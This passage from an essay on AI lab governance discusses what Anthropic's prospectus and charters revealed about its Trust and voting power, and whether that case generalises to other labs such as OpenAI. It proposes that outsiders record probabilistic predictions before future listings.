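The intended audience may also have affected what Anthropic wrote. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down both the danger of its work and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, legal liability made the prospectus more reliable about votes but did not make it a fuller account of how Anthropic thinks about risk.

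### Can one company stand for the others?

Outsiders probably know less about most private labs than they knew about Anthropic, which volunteered a good deal of information and still does. For example, it did not have to publish its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the Trust. Enough people were also curious about Anthropic to buy copies of its charters and compare what they found. Few seem to have done the same for xAI or Thinking Machines Lab.

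Stein-Perlman could find the Trust's powers partly because the Trust elects directors through a class of shares, so Anthropic had to set out those powers in its charter. If Anthropic had used a private voting agreement instead, he might have found nothing.

In another way, Anthropic was unusually hard for outsiders to understand, because few companies divide power among a trust, seven founders and employees. At a lab where one founder has most of the votes and runs the business, an outsider who guessed that the founder decides everything might be more accurate than the people who spent years studying Anthropic were about Anthropic.

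The test also works only for labs that go public. A lab that stays private, or sells itself to a larger company, may never have to publish a full account of its governance. Founders with an embarrassing side agreement have a reason to avoid listing, or to cancel the agreement first, so the labs that do list may have less to hide than the rest. Nobody can measure the size of this effect by looking at one company.

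OpenAI could provide a second case if it lists in 2027, as Sam Altman has suggested. Outsiders could make it a better test by writing down their predictions beforehand and giving each one a probability. They might predict, for example, whether other shareholders can remove a director whom the nonprofit wants to keep, and whether the Safety and Security Committee must approve large training runs. None of the claims in the scorecard came with a probability, so there is no way to tell whether the people who were right about Anthropic had good reason to be confident or were lucky.
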